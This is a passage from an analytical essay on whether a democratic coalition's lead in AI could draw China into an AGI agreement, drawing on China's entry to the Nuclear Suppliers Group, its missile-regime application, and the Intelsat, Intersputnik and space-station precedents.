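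Neither government took up the idea of pacing. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that the state newspaper China Daily called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy, argues there that China takes AI risk seriously but does not accept that its own progress is the problem. In September 2026, however, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither measure includes verification or enforcement or changes the balance of AI power.

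### How large the lead must be

A lead draws a rival in only if it makes catching up look unlikely. Suppose accepting the coalition's terms is worth 4 to the rival, catching up is worth 10, and trying and failing is worth 1. If q is the chance of catching up, the rival prefers the terms when 10q + 1(1 − q) is less than 4, which is when q is below one third. If the rival thought it had an even chance, the coalition would have to offer terms worth more than 5.5.

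This calculation assumes that the offer lapses if the rival turns it down. If the rival could try, fail and then accept the same terms, it would risk only what it spent on the attempt, and even a small chance of success could be worth taking. The coalition therefore needs a deadline. But it would still want the rival's programme closed after the deadline, so Beijing would have reason to expect a second offer.

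Amodei expects a lead in AI to grow by itself. Each generation of AI can help design the next, so the leader might keep increasing its advantage and become hard to catch. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that such a lead would bring dominance. They suggest that AI may improve in many small steps, none of them decisive, so a country at the thirtieth step might dominate one at the fifteenth but not one at the twenty-ninth. Catching up may also be easier than pushing ahead, partly because a follower can learn from the leader's models. They concede that AI which rapidly improved itself could open a large gap, but add that such progress would make it more likely that nobody stayed in control.

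In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to be in, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. Amodei's answer is that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, so that nuclear weapons would no longer protect a weaker state. He is unsure of this but considers the risk too great to take. The uncertainty is a problem for the entente, because a rival that trusts its nuclear weapons has less reason to accept the coalition's terms.

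### How long it must last

The coalition also needs enough time to make an offer, agree on inspections and show that it keeps its word. The G7 countries took about four years to agree on the missile regime, even though they were allies and the regime was informal. Amodei's case for having that much time is that China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that powerful AI will probably arrive within those years.

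Theft could end the lead much sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that observers generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. They expect that reaching level four or five will take much longer than a few months. A competitor that stole the leading model's weights would catch up, although it would still need the skill to improve on the model.

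China would remain outside any common rules while the coalition waited for its lead to take effect. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that Amodei treats universal participation as a distant goal, even though losing control of AI would affect members and non-members alike. The objection applies more to the 2024 plan than to the 2026 one, which allows talks with China to begin before the democracies agree among themselves.

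### What the rival cannot get alone

Some benefits of AI are hard to withhold. New medicines reach other countries through trade, and scientific results spread through publication. A coalition can more easily withhold the computing power to run advanced models at scale, early access to the best models, and a promise not to use them against a state that joins. Computing power and early access are worth less to China the more capable its own models are. NDTV reports that Chinese developers have narrowed the gap despite American restrictions, and that Beijing has avoided Nvidia's H200 chips, which Washington was willing to sell, to develop its own industry. China turned down this benefit because it would have deepened its dependence on American chips.

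China would find the promise of safety harder to replace and also harder to believe. A decisive lead would make the coalition's offer more attractive, but the members would then need China's agreement less, and China would no longer have a programme to fall back on if they stopped sharing. A moderate lead might work better, because the members would still have something to gain from keeping China inside.

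### What a rival might do instead

A rival that expects to be permanently inferior can speed up, steal the technology or use force. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an article criticising Amodei, faults him for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look like aggression to another and provoke similar measures. An entente is especially exposed to this because it announces that it aims for military superiority years before it has to deliver what it offers the rival. In RAND's model, making second place worse strengthens the temptation to accelerate, and the entente's strategy would start by making second place worse.

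Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state might sabotage a rival's data centres or strike them with missiles if it expected the rival's AGI to put it under the rival's control. They also list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing. The danger grows with the lead, so the advantage that is supposed to persuade China to negotiate also gives it more reason to attack. China would bargain only if it preferred the coalition's terms to both catching up and fighting.

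They argue more broadly that racing does not serve even the winner. They start from the payoffs they think supporters of racing have in mind and revise them in three stages. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

| One country's payoff | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | Only the other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
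| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that a lead brings dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma and the bottom row a coordination game, like the two cases in RAND's model. Even in the bottom row, a country that expects the other to race does better by racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it were certain that its opponent would race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because holding back makes an opponent less likely to race.

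They also argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, citing low government investment and the many leading models whose weights anyone could download. This argument is less convincing a year later. War on the Rocks quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan gives AI a central place. But Chinese developers still release many open models, and according to Trivium China Podcast, about 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones.

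### The single-country alternative

Supporters of the entente can reply that its critics compare it with international cooperation that is not achievable. Chris McGuire, who led American AI policy towards China under President Biden, describes an agreement as "extremely unlikely today" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, though he thinks Washington can make one more likely. If the United States is going to pursue AGI anyway, the relevant comparison is between a project it runs alone and one it shares with allies. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. An American project of that kind would give China the same reasons for fear as an allied one, but the United States would have no partners who might restrain it or insist on an offer to outsiders.

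This reply is persuasive if a national project is the likely alternative, and if the allies would have a real say. It is weaker if the alternative is the situation in 2026, when competing companies built the most advanced models. Turning that competition into a government-backed alliance could alarm Beijing more than leaving it alone. An alliance could also provoke Beijing further by adding the money and chip industries of several countries.

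Some supporters of a deal think that pressure is needed even for one that lets China keep its programme. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to seek a mutual deal by threatening to throttle trade. This leverage comes from trade, so it does not require a decisive lead in AI. Washington has already used access to nuclear trade as leverage on China. But NDTV notes that China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, which the United States needs for missiles and drones, and that American data centres rely on Chinese components.

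### What would have to be observed

If exclusion draws a rival in, China should become more interested in the coalition's terms as the allied lead grows and less interested as it shrinks. On the opposite view, China would respond to a growing lead with more spending, secrecy and theft. A clear test would need the lead to grow for a reason outside China's control, such as stricter enforcement of chip controls, because a lead that grew after Beijing cut its own spending would prove little.

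A slowdown in China's frontier training that outsiders could verify would be stronger evidence than an application to join. So would Chinese negotiators asking about inspection, access and votes rather than only about lifting export controls. China could judge the offer by whether the coalition had kept its promises to countries that had already accepted the terms, including after a political quarrel with one of its members.

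The evidence from the autumn of 2026 leans against the strategy. China had narrowed the gap, avoided chips it could have bought, and rejected pacing. It agreed to talk about AI risks, but a shared fear of accidents would explain that just as well as exclusion. This evidence is not a full test of the strategy, because no coalition had yet offered China a share of the benefits on stated terms. It shows how Beijing responds when the United States withholds technology without making such an offer.

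## Why China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group and applied to the missile regime

Between 1985 and 2004, the United States withheld nuclear and space technology from China and told Beijing fairly precisely what it would have to do to get it. Over the same period, China went from condemning the supplier regimes as cartels to joining the NSG and applying to the MTCR. This record is good evidence about why a rival asks to join a club that others founded.

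American officials, Chinese statements and scholars point to four motives. China may have wanted to be seen as a responsible power, to have a say in the rules, to gain access to trade and technology, or to ease American pressure, and each motive would leave different evidence.

| Motive | What to expect if it was decisive | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | China joins groups that others respect and avoids embarrassing sales around the date of entry | It accepts bad publicity to protect a sale |
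| A say in the rules | China prefers the group that writes the most important rules, and uses its vote there | It picks the less important group when it could join either |
| Access | China moves when licences or contracts depend on it | It declines when the reward on offer is large |
| American pressure | China moves after sanctions or before summits, and does no more than Washington asks | It moves when Washington is not pressing |

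The four motives lead to some of the same predictions. A White House visit, for instance, brings prestige, a chance of trade concessions and American demands, so a Chinese concession just before one fits three of the four motives. The most useful evidence comes from moments when the motives lead to different predictions.

### The choice of 1995

The fullest account of the nuclear side is *Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2004), the record of a House Committee on International Relations hearing held ten days before the NSG admitted China. The only witness was John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation. His account is an American one, given to defend the U.S. decision to support China's entry.

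The two governments initialled an agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation in July 1985, and it entered into force that December. Congress barred American companies from exporting anything under the agreement until the president certified that China met certain non-proliferation standards. No president did so for 12 years, for reasons that Wolf would discuss only in a closed session.

In 1994 American officials began to think China was taking the issue more seriously, and they told Beijing that the agreement might come into use if China took certain steps. In 1995 they asked it to join either the NSG or the Zangger Committee, a smaller group of nuclear exporters. The committee interprets exporters' obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires international inspection only of nuclear exports and the plants that use them. Since 1992 the NSG has required inspection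 of all the buyer's nuclear activities, a condition called full-scope safeguards.

China chose the Zangger Committee for a reason Wolf called obvious. China was supplying Pakistan with a nuclear power reactor at Chashma. Pakistan accepted inspectors at that reactor but not throughout its nuclear programme, which included weapons.

This explanation probably needs refining, because Wolf also testified that the NSG's rules had always allowed new members to complete contracts they had signed before joining. If so, China could have entered the NSG in 1995 and still finished the first Chashma reactor, but it could not have signed a contract for a second. By choosing the committee, China could finish the first reactor and remained free to make new nuclear deals with Pakistan.

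China's choice of the committee over the NSG comes close to a controlled comparison, because Washington would have accepted either group. Both offered the same reward, which was nuclear trade with the United States and some relief from its pressure. The NSG also offered more standing and influence, but its rules would have cost China more sales. The choice therefore implies that in 1995 China valued the extra standing and influence less than the sales to Pakistan it would have lost. This inference assumes that officials in Beijing believed Washington would treat the two groups as equally good, as Wolf said it did.

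### What pressure achieved in the 1990s

China might have sought to join neither group without pressure, so its choice does not show that the pressure was weak. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2005), a report for the US Congress, describes one example. In February 1996 the press disclosed that a Chinese state company had shipped 5,000 ring magnets to Pakistan for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The secretary of state told the Export-Import Bank, which finances purchases from American companies, to suspend support for deals in China for a month. In May China promised not to help nuclear plants that inspectors could not visit. Washington imposed no sanctions, and the bank resumed normal business.

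China's other steps followed within two years. It issued nuclear export rules in September 1997, joined the Zangger Committee in October and promised the United States not to start any new nuclear cooperation with Iran. President Clinton signed the certifications in January 1998, and Congress did not block them.

Wolf told the committee how China wrote its next set of rules, which covered industrial goods with nuclear uses. American negotiators wanted China to publish a control list quickly, but the Chinese side said drawing one up was complicated. Dick Stratford, one of the Americans, offered them the NSG's own list, which already existed in Chinese, and they replied that they could not copy it slavishly. The list China published in 1998 matched the NSG's down to the indentations. China therefore had the group's lists in its own regulations almost six years before it applied, and membership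 would add little to that part of the burden.

The certifications did not open the market at once. China had not given a general promise not to pass American nuclear technology to third countries, so Washington asked for assurances for each licence. The two governments settled the matter only in September 2003. Zaborsky's 2004 article *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* counts just 20 American nuclear export licences for China between August 1998 and June 2004.

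### The application of 2004

The NSG added China to its outreach programme in 1997. In 2002, when Wolf chaired the group, his briefing papers noted that China might be interested in joining. That May, the chair told members in a report that China had asked how the group treated existing contracts. In 2003 the members agreed by consensus to pursue China's membership over the next year. That autumn Chinese officials in Vienna asked again how the exemption for existing contracts worked, which Wolf considered a sure sign that China was serious.

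China applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group on 26 January 2004. It promised to follow the group's guidelines and control lists once admitted, and to write full-scope safeguards into its law. On 5 May it signed a contract for a second reactor at Chashma, 23 days before the members approved its entry. Because the contract came first, the reactor was exempt from the group's full-scope safeguards rule.

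The timing annoyed members of Congress. Gary Ackerman asked Wolf whether the administration had seen the contract. Wolf said it had asked China for full information but not, as far as he knew, for the contract itself. Ackerman thought Washington was wasting its leverage, because China wanted something the United States could grant. Wolf replied that membership gave the United States less leverage than Ackerman supposed, and that adding conditions at the last moment would only end the cooperation already under way. The administration did tell China that it expected support for two proposals, a ban on further transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology and a stricter inspection requirement for buyers.

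China's entry met less opposition inside the group than in Washington. Zaborsky reports that Under Secretary of State John Bolton and some Pentagon officials privately opposed it. Russia had doubts about Estonia and Lithuania, so 21 European Union countries wanted to discuss the four pending applications, from China, Estonia, Lithuania and Malta, together. Wolf told a congressman he believed the group would probably accept China if the United States stayed neutral. Members wanted a major supplier inside, as the theory of exporters' cartels predicts.

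By 2004 China already had most of R, because the certifications were six years old. Joining would add E, the extra standing and influence, and A, any further access that depended on membership. The exemption had cut the cost of joining well below C, and joining made sense once E + A exceeded that smaller cost. The lower cost could explain the change since 1995 even if China's desire for standing and influence had not grown.

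Access to American nuclear technology probably gave China some reason to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to Zaborsky, senior State Department officials said that they would continue to tie nuclear trade to China's export record and its NSG membership. China was planning to spend up to $35 billion over a decade on 30 power reactors. In early September 2004, three months after China joined, American officials announced licences for reactor components. But China could have done without American technology, because it could also buy elsewhere. Wolf remarked that the Chinese would "acquire technology from somewhere", besides developing their own.

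The contract of 5 May counts against the idea that China joined mainly for its standing. A government that cared most about its reputation would have signed much earlier or dropped the deal, and Zaborsky reports that China's narrow reading of the rules angered many members. But the hurry to sign also suggests that China expected the rule to bind it after it joined, or at least expected others to hold it to the rule.

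### What China did with its seat

China's later conduct shows how little membership restricted it. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs 2017) draws on conversations with officials who had taken part in the group's work. When China joined, it told the members that it would keep supplying fuel for the two Chashma reactors in Pakistan, and it disclosed no plans for others. In 2008 the members exempted India from the full-scope rule at the urging of the United States. Two years later China announced that it would supply two more reactors, Chashma-3 and Chashma-4. It claimed that an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them but produced no contract to support this. The United States formally objected, but the members eventually stopped pursuing the matter.

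Russia had also claimed that an old agreement covered its planned reactor sales to India, and it too had declined to produce a contract. The NSG's rules bound its strongest members only loosely, so joining was safer for China than the written guidelines suggest.

The seat also gave China a vote it could use against its rival India. The United States announced its support for India's membership in 2011. By 2015, Hibbs writes, China had said it would not back India as long as Washington opposed China's own entry to the MTCR. It later demanded that India first join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, which India will not do. These events came too late to explain China's 2004 application, though China may have valued a veto before it had a specific use for it.

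### Satellites and missile sanctions

The dispute over China's missile exports was longer and more bitter. In 1991 the United States imposed sanctions over alleged exports of M-11 missiles to Pakistan and a planned sale of M-9 technology to Syria. It lifted them in 1992 after China promised to observe the MTCR's limits. Reports then surfaced that China had sent Pakistan 34 complete M-11s, and the United States imposed sanctions again in 1993.

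China denied that it had broken its promise. It said that the M-11 could carry 500 kilograms only 280 kilometres, below the regime's threshold of 300. American experts answered that the missile would easily fly another 20 kilometres with small changes to its load. In a joint statement with the United States in October 1994, China accepted the American principle of "inherent capability", under which a missile exceeds the limit if it can carry 500 kilograms more than 300 kilometres, whatever range the seller advertises. The statement also said that the two governments would work towards eventual Chinese membership.

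Three months later the United States and China signed an agreement on commercial space launches, which allowed China to put 15 American-built satellites into geosynchronous orbit by the end of 2001. American companies needed an export licence to send a satellite to China for launch, so Washington could stop the business at any time. Washington came to use access to these launches as its main reward for restraint on missiles and the loss of access as its main penalty.

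The penalties were broad because of an unusual provision, the Helms Amendment, which extended sanctions on one Chinese company to all Chinese government activity affecting missiles, electronics, space systems or military aircraft. The State Department held that satellites fell under the sanctions because the MTCR's control list includes satellite parts. In September 2001 it penalised China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for transferring missile technology to Pakistan, which blocked satellite exports to the whole country for two years. The launch agreement lapsed at the end of 2001. In September 2003 the State Department penalised Norinco, a large state arms company, and blocked satellites for two more years. It waived a wider import ban for a year, which could have affected about $12 billion of Chinese goods.

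That same month China's foreign minister wrote to the MTCR's chairman that China was ready to consider membership. Kerr and Boese, in *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups*, note that the chairman, a Polish ambassador, had already invited Beijing to take part. Talks began in February 2004. In July a vice foreign minister said China was willing to join.

The date of China's formal application to the missile regime is less clear than that of its NSG application. In the Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls* (2005), Anupam Srivastava says China applied in July 2004. Zaborsky wrote that China had not yet officially applied, in an article published as members prepared to meet in Seoul in October 2004.

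### Zaborsky's commercial explanation

Zaborsky argues that the wish for profitable deals was a powerful motive behind China's new attitude to both regimes. On the missile side, the benefits he names include a new quota of satellite launches and a part in the International Space Station, a 16-nation project that China could help pay for and learn from. China had put its first astronaut in orbit in October 2003, but American officials responded coolly to the idea of its joining the station and said its technology was not mature.

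The third prize was recognition as a full market economy, which would have lowered tariffs on Chinese goods and helped Chinese exporters defend themselves against charges of selling below cost. It might also have changed the sanctions. Kan explains that the Helms Amendment applied so broadly because Washington classed China as a non-market economy, a status the Commerce Department agreed in April 2004 to review.

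Membership could also bring some protection from sanctions. Spector notes that states such as Israel have gained exemption from possible American missile sanctions by pledging to Washington to follow the MTCR guidelines. Kan reports that critics of Chinese membership warned it would shield China in a similar way. The protection would have been partial, since Washington could still penalise individual companies in member states for breaking the regime's rules, but it would still have been useful to China. By Zaborsky's later count in SpaceNews, Chinese companies received 80 of the 115 penalties that the State Department imposed on foreign companies between January 2001 and April 2005.

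China had reason to want these prizes, but one episode suggests that they did not decide the matter. In March 1998 staff of the US National Security Council proposed a "China missile deal", according to a leaked memo that Kan describes. The United States would allow more satellite launches, waive sanctions and support China's membership of the MTCR, and in return China would control its missile exports effectively. The Clinton administration did encourage China to join and proposed more launches. At the Beijing summit that June, China declined, saying that it was "actively studying" membership. It moved towards applying five years later, when satellite exports had stopped and, as far as the public record shows, no comparable package was on offer.

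China may have valued the launches more once it had lost them. Joining would also require less change than before, because in August 2002 China had published missile export rules and a control list modelled on the MTCR's. In both the nuclear and the missile case, it put a version of the club's list into its own regulations before applying, so membership would add little to its formal commitments. The missile rules were looser than the MTCR's, however. Kan points out that they lacked the strong presumption against exporting the largest missiles.

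Zaborsky doubted that membership would benefit China as much as Beijing hoped. Brazil had joined the MTCR expecting space technology but instead faced American pressure to curb its rocket programme. He thought mistrust would cause China similar difficulties.

### Why the missile regime said no

Officials cited poor enforcement as the reason for refusing China. In the weeks before the Seoul meeting, the United States penalised eight Chinese companies, and press reports alleged missile-related sales to Iran during the membership talks. At the next annual meeting, in Madrid in September 2005, the members did not take up China's application. Srivastava interviewed American and British officials and found that Russia and Britain were more willing than the United States to acknowledge progress. But all the members agreed that China still had to block many more sensitive exports.

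China had little capacity to enforce its export controls. Zaborsky wrote in SpaceNews that a commerce ministry office with seven employees licensed all exports of civilian goods that could be used in weapons of mass destruction. Many border posts had no equipment to detect controlled items. He also doubted the government's will to enforce its rules, and suspected it had decided that supporting Iran and Pakistan was worth the sanctions.

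Zaborsky wrote that Washington also feared membership of the missile regime would improve the Chinese missiles aimed at the United States. Members share sensitive information and transfer rocket technology to one another on easier terms, and satellite launch rockets have much in common with long-range missiles. After three failed Chinese launches in the 1990s, two American satellite makers, Hughes and Loral, gave China rocket design information without the necessary licences. A congressional committee concluded that such information would probably reach China's missile programme. In June 2005 China tested a submarine-launched missile able to reach parts of the United States from waters near the Chinese coast.

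The missile regime's members worried, much as the founders of an AGI consortium would, that China would gain a capability it could use against them. The NSG's members had less reason to worry. Zaborsky thinks China's entry to that group had firmer support in Washington partly because China was already an acknowledged nuclear power. Better export licences for power reactors would not change the nuclear balance much. China applied to both groups within months, and only the NSG, where its gain threatened the members less, admitted it. But China's enforcement was also better on the nuclear side, so either difference might account for the result.

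### Reasons from Beijing

Chinese official statements use the language of responsibility and fairness. According to Kerr and Boese, the government's December 2003 white paper on nonproliferation dealt mostly with China's export controls and stressed that they matched international norms. The government published it six days before Premier Wen Jiabao visited the White House.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs puts more weight on influence and trade. In *China and Multilateral Export Control Mechanisms* (2024), it insists that all countries, especially developing ones, have a right to help make export control rules. It presents China as a member that helps revise the NSG's guidelines while protecting peaceful nuclear trade. It mentions only continuing "contact" with the MTCR, not China's 2004 application to join, and urges export control groups not to interfere with legitimate commerce.

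Wolf's testimony agrees with the ministry on one point. When Ackerman asked what China would gain by joining, Wolf said the most important thing would probably be its place in the main group that sets the rules for nuclear trade. Pressed further, he said he could not answer for China. The ministry's page dates from 20 years after the event, and governments prefer to describe their decisions as principled. Neither Wolf nor the ministry would be likely to say that Beijing had yielded to Washington.

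Influence over the rules, which Wolf described as the greatest benefit, does not seem to have been decisive. China had the same reason to join the NSG in 1995, when the United States invited it, but did not join for another nine years.

### Summits and the calendar

Kan's chronology allows a rough test of the effect of American pressure, since it dates both China's promises and its leaders' meetings with American presidents.

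| Chinese step | Date | Next meeting | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the Zangger Committee | 16 October 1997 | Jiang and Clinton, Washington, 29 October | 13 |
| Issues rules on industrial goods with nuclear uses | 17 June 1998 | Jiang and Clinton, Beijing, 29 June | 12 |
| Issues rules on biological exports | 14 October 2002 | Jiang and Bush, Texas, 25 October | 11 |
| Publishes nonproliferation white paper | 3 December 2003 | Wen and Bush, Washington, 9 December | 6 |

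Kan concludes that China treated non-proliferation more as part of its relations with Washington than as a commitment to international standards. The pattern does not show whether China was responding to pressure or wanted a successful summit, which would have brought prestige at home and perhaps trade concessions. The NSG application does not fit the pattern, because China filed it seven weeks after Wen's visit and the group's members had been inviting China since the previous year.

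China also applied pressure. In 2000 its officials warned that it would withhold cooperation on arms control if the United States deployed missile defences, and would continue missile exports if Taiwan received such defences. In 2002 an unnamed foreign ministry official argued that American arms sales to Taiwan were a kind of proliferation. Srivastava calls this a "bargain-embedded approach", meaning that China complied narrowly, and largely for tactical reasons. He gives the example of the company Norinco. After the United States imposed new sanctions in December 2004, Norinco offered to set up an internal system for obeying export rules if Washington lifted the sanctions, but Washington refused.

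### Status and learning

Scholars who study China's change of policy put more emphasis on reputation than Zaborsky does. In their 2000 article *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, Gill and Medeiros examine the nuclear test ban, which China signed in 1996 despite its military scientists' deep reservations. After France's last test that January, China was the only country still testing. Neighbours protested, and so did developing countries whose cause Beijing claimed to champion. When China stopped testing, its government said it was responding in part to the appeal of states without nuclear weapons.

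China's signing of the test ban is better evidence of concern for reputation than anything in the NSG record, because the ban limited China's own arsenal, while the NSG limited only its sales. But money was also involved, since Japan had frozen grant aid over China's nuclear tests. After China signed, the two countries began negotiating a loan package of about $5.3 billion, and Japan restored the grants in 1997.

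In *Reluctant Restraint*, which covers 1980 to 2004, Medeiros argues that American diplomacy had a significant and lasting effect on China's behaviour, partly by bringing Beijing to recognise the dangers of proliferation. China may therefore have restricted exports for a reason that the four motives leave out, which is that it came to think the spread of nuclear weapons was bad for China. Wolf thought so too, and pointed to China's active part in talks on North Korea's weapons. But a government that had wholly accepted the argument would not have been so keen to sell reactors to Pakistan, even reactors under inspection. The change seems to have been partial, and it went further for nuclear goods than for missiles, where Medeiros calls China a "reluctant participant".

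Johnston's *Social States* distinguishes three ways diplomats change through contact with others: mimicking, in which newcomers copy what a group does; social influence, in which they respond to praise and shame; and persuasion, in which they come to believe the group's arguments. Johnston finds that Chinese officials accepted more restrictive arms control commitments as their contact with other states increased. His cases are the main disarmament forums and a regional security forum in Asia, and they end in 2000, so they apply to the supplier regimes only by analogy. Stratford's story about the copied control list looks like mimicking. Wolf hoped for persuasion, since he told the committee that regular exposure to the views of 40 other countries could "only help".

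Research in Chinese does not settle why China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group and applied to the missile regime in 2004. The main works that Gill and Medeiros list, such as Zhu Mingquan's book on nuclear proliferation and a volume on disarmament edited by Pan Zhenqiang, date from the mid-1990s, well before China applied to either. Gill and Medeiros found Chinese writing on arms control more descriptive than analytical, with little insight into how the government made its decisions.

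### What can be separated

Fairly good evidence suggests that in 1995 China valued its nuclear business with Pakistan more than the extra standing and influence that the NSG offered. American pressure and the promise of access got it into the Zangger Committee in 1997, but it did not join the NSG until 2004, nine years after the American invitation. It applied that year, when it could keep the Pakistan business and still gain the standing and influence.

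The motives behind the 2004 application are much harder to separate, because achieving one aim helped achieve the others. In RUSI's *China inside Nuclear Suppliers Group*, an officer who had chaired an expert group in another export control regime described entry as a kind of passport to the remaining regimes. He thought it would also make the European Union's arms embargo on China hard to maintain. Srivastava argued that China needed a reputation for guarding technology to attract foreign investment in advanced industries. If a good reputation brings contracts, the desire for standing and the desire for trade lead to the same decision. The public evidence does not show which argument persuaded China's leaders, though records of the government's own deliberations might.

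### What the record does to the two views

Sceptics of an allied AGI consortium are right that exporters courted China, but they overstate the difference, from China's side, between clubs that restrict exports and clubs that pool a capability. China hoped to gain technology from both the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the missile regime, and some of the largest benefits on offer, such as satellite launches and the space station, came from other countries' capabilities. A consortium would attract China in the same way, and more strongly if it succeeded. The members' behaviour supports the sceptics better, because members kept China out partly over the threat that its entry would strengthen the weapons aimed at the United States.

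The nuclear record gives some support to the view that an allied lead would bring China to terms. Withholding technology and setting conditions for access changed China's laws and some of its conduct, but slowly. Nineteen years passed between the first nuclear agreement and China's entry to the NSG, and nine between the American invitation and China's application to the missile regime. An alliance that expected AGI within a few years could not wait that long.

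Excluding China also reduced Washington's leverage. Zaborsky notes that sanctions had little effect on most of the Chinese companies Washington penalised, because they did no business with American partners. For this reason some experts wanted China included in the space station project, which would have given it something to lose. A coalition that denied China every benefit from the start would have the same problem, unless its lead were so large that the promise of future access gave it leverage.

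Above all, the regimes required little of China. Neither asked it to give up its own weapons, reactors or rockets, and the NSG let it keep the Pakistani contracts it had signed before joining. By contrast, Amodei's 2024 plan would have had China stop competing altogether, and second-tier membership in an AGI consortium would require it to close its frontier programme. The nearest equivalent of the NSG's exemption would be to let China finish any AI training it had begun before joining, which might be the training the founders most wanted to prevent.

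## What rival powers did when others pooled a technology

Five projects come closer to an AGI consortium than the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the missile regime, whose members built nothing together. The projects concerned communications satellites, a space station, satellite navigation, nuclear fusion and atomic energy. In each, governments put a technology under joint control, or proposed to, and a rival power had to decide how to respond. This section compares what the members pooled, whether and on what terms they invited the rival, what the rival did, and whether the rival's own project succeeded.

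### Intelsat and Intersputnik

The United States, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes it as a model for an American-led AGI project and describes its terms. Members put in capital and paid for the service they used. In return, they got a share of the profits and free access to the inventions and technical data. Comsat, a private company the US government set up for the purpose, managed the system.

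Each member's share of the votes was based on its use of the network, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes, and a cap on later members' votes kept the American share at or above 50.5 percent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 percent on top of the American votes, which meant winning over some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra share required fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held that much, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it, though Washington still needed some allied support.

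The United States also invited the Soviet Union to join Intelsat, the satellite communications consortium. According to *Intersputnik*, a secret 1972 CIA memorandum, Moscow would have held 0.5 percent of the votes, because votes were based on international calls and most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic. Moscow also objected to Intelsat's aim of a single global system, which it saw as hostile to its own Molniya satellites, and to the rule that members must belong to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which shut out East Germany, North Korea, North Vietnam and China.

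In 1967 the Soviet Union proposed its own satellite communications organisation, Intersputnik, with one vote for each member. Nine communist states signed the founding agreement in November 1971. In spring 1972 Intelsat had 83 members, seven working satellites and more than 50 ground stations, while most Intersputnik members had not begun to build a station. The CIA doubted that equal votes would give the other members much influence, because only the Soviet Union had the rockets and satellites.

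Whether Intersputnik succeeded depends on what Moscow wanted from it. Forethought calls it tiny beside Intelsat, and Downing, in *Cooperation and Competition in Satellite Communication*, counts 14 Intersputnik members in 1984 against 108 for Intelsat. Downing also finds that Intersputnik was growing and cheap. In 1981 the first ten minutes of a television channel cost 990 gold francs on Intersputnik and 2,500 on Intelsat, partly because the Soviet Union paid to build and launch the satellites. When an Indian communications satellite failed in the early 1980s, Moscow lent India one of its own for nearly a year for free. Intersputnik never threatened Intelsat's business, but it gave the Soviet bloc a television network and poorer countries a second supplier.

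Intelsat's permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, met some of the Soviet objections. They capped the American vote at 40 percent, moved management from Comsat to Intelsat itself, and included a procedure for setting up separate systems. The Soviet Union became a customer but still did not join. The two superpowers ran their crisis hotline partly over Intelsat satellites, under an agreement worded so that Moscow did not have to deal formally with the organisation. In 1985 the Soviet communications ministry signed a memorandum on wider use of the network. The Los Angeles Times' *The Soviets will not join Intelsat at the present* (1985) reported that the charter allowed them to join at any time. Four years later a US Senate committee's study, reproduced as *Soviet Space Cooperation*, noted that they still had not joined.

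Eight of Intersputnik's nine founders eventually joined Intelsat, and the ninth, East Germany, no longer existed. Romania joined in May 1990, a few months after its revolution, and the Soviet Union in May 1991, seven months before it dissolved. Czechoslovakia, Poland, Hungary, Bulgaria, Mongolia and Cuba had joined by 2000. Intelsat had been far ahead for twenty years before any of them joined. The Soviet Union became a customer because of that lead, but it joined only when the Cold War was ending. The dates of entry are in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*.

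China took a shorter route, taking its seat in the ITU in 1972 and joining Intelsat in August 1977, when it declared Taiwan's earlier signature void. It did not launch its first communications satellite into the high orbit that Intelsat used until 1984.

A comparison with Inmarsat, a satellite organisation for shipping founded in 1979, suggests that voting power mattered to Moscow. Downing puts the Soviet stake at 14 percent, second only to the American 23 percent, and the Soviet Union was among Inmarsat's most active members. The Soviet Union also had a large merchant fleet that needed the service, so voting power may not fully explain its participation.

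### The International Space Station

The United States planned its space station in the 1980s with Canada, Japan and European countries, and in 1993 it invited Russia to join. Russia had more experience of long stays in orbit than any other country. It had also started building a successor to its Mir station but could no longer afford to finish it, and a core section of it became part of the joint station.

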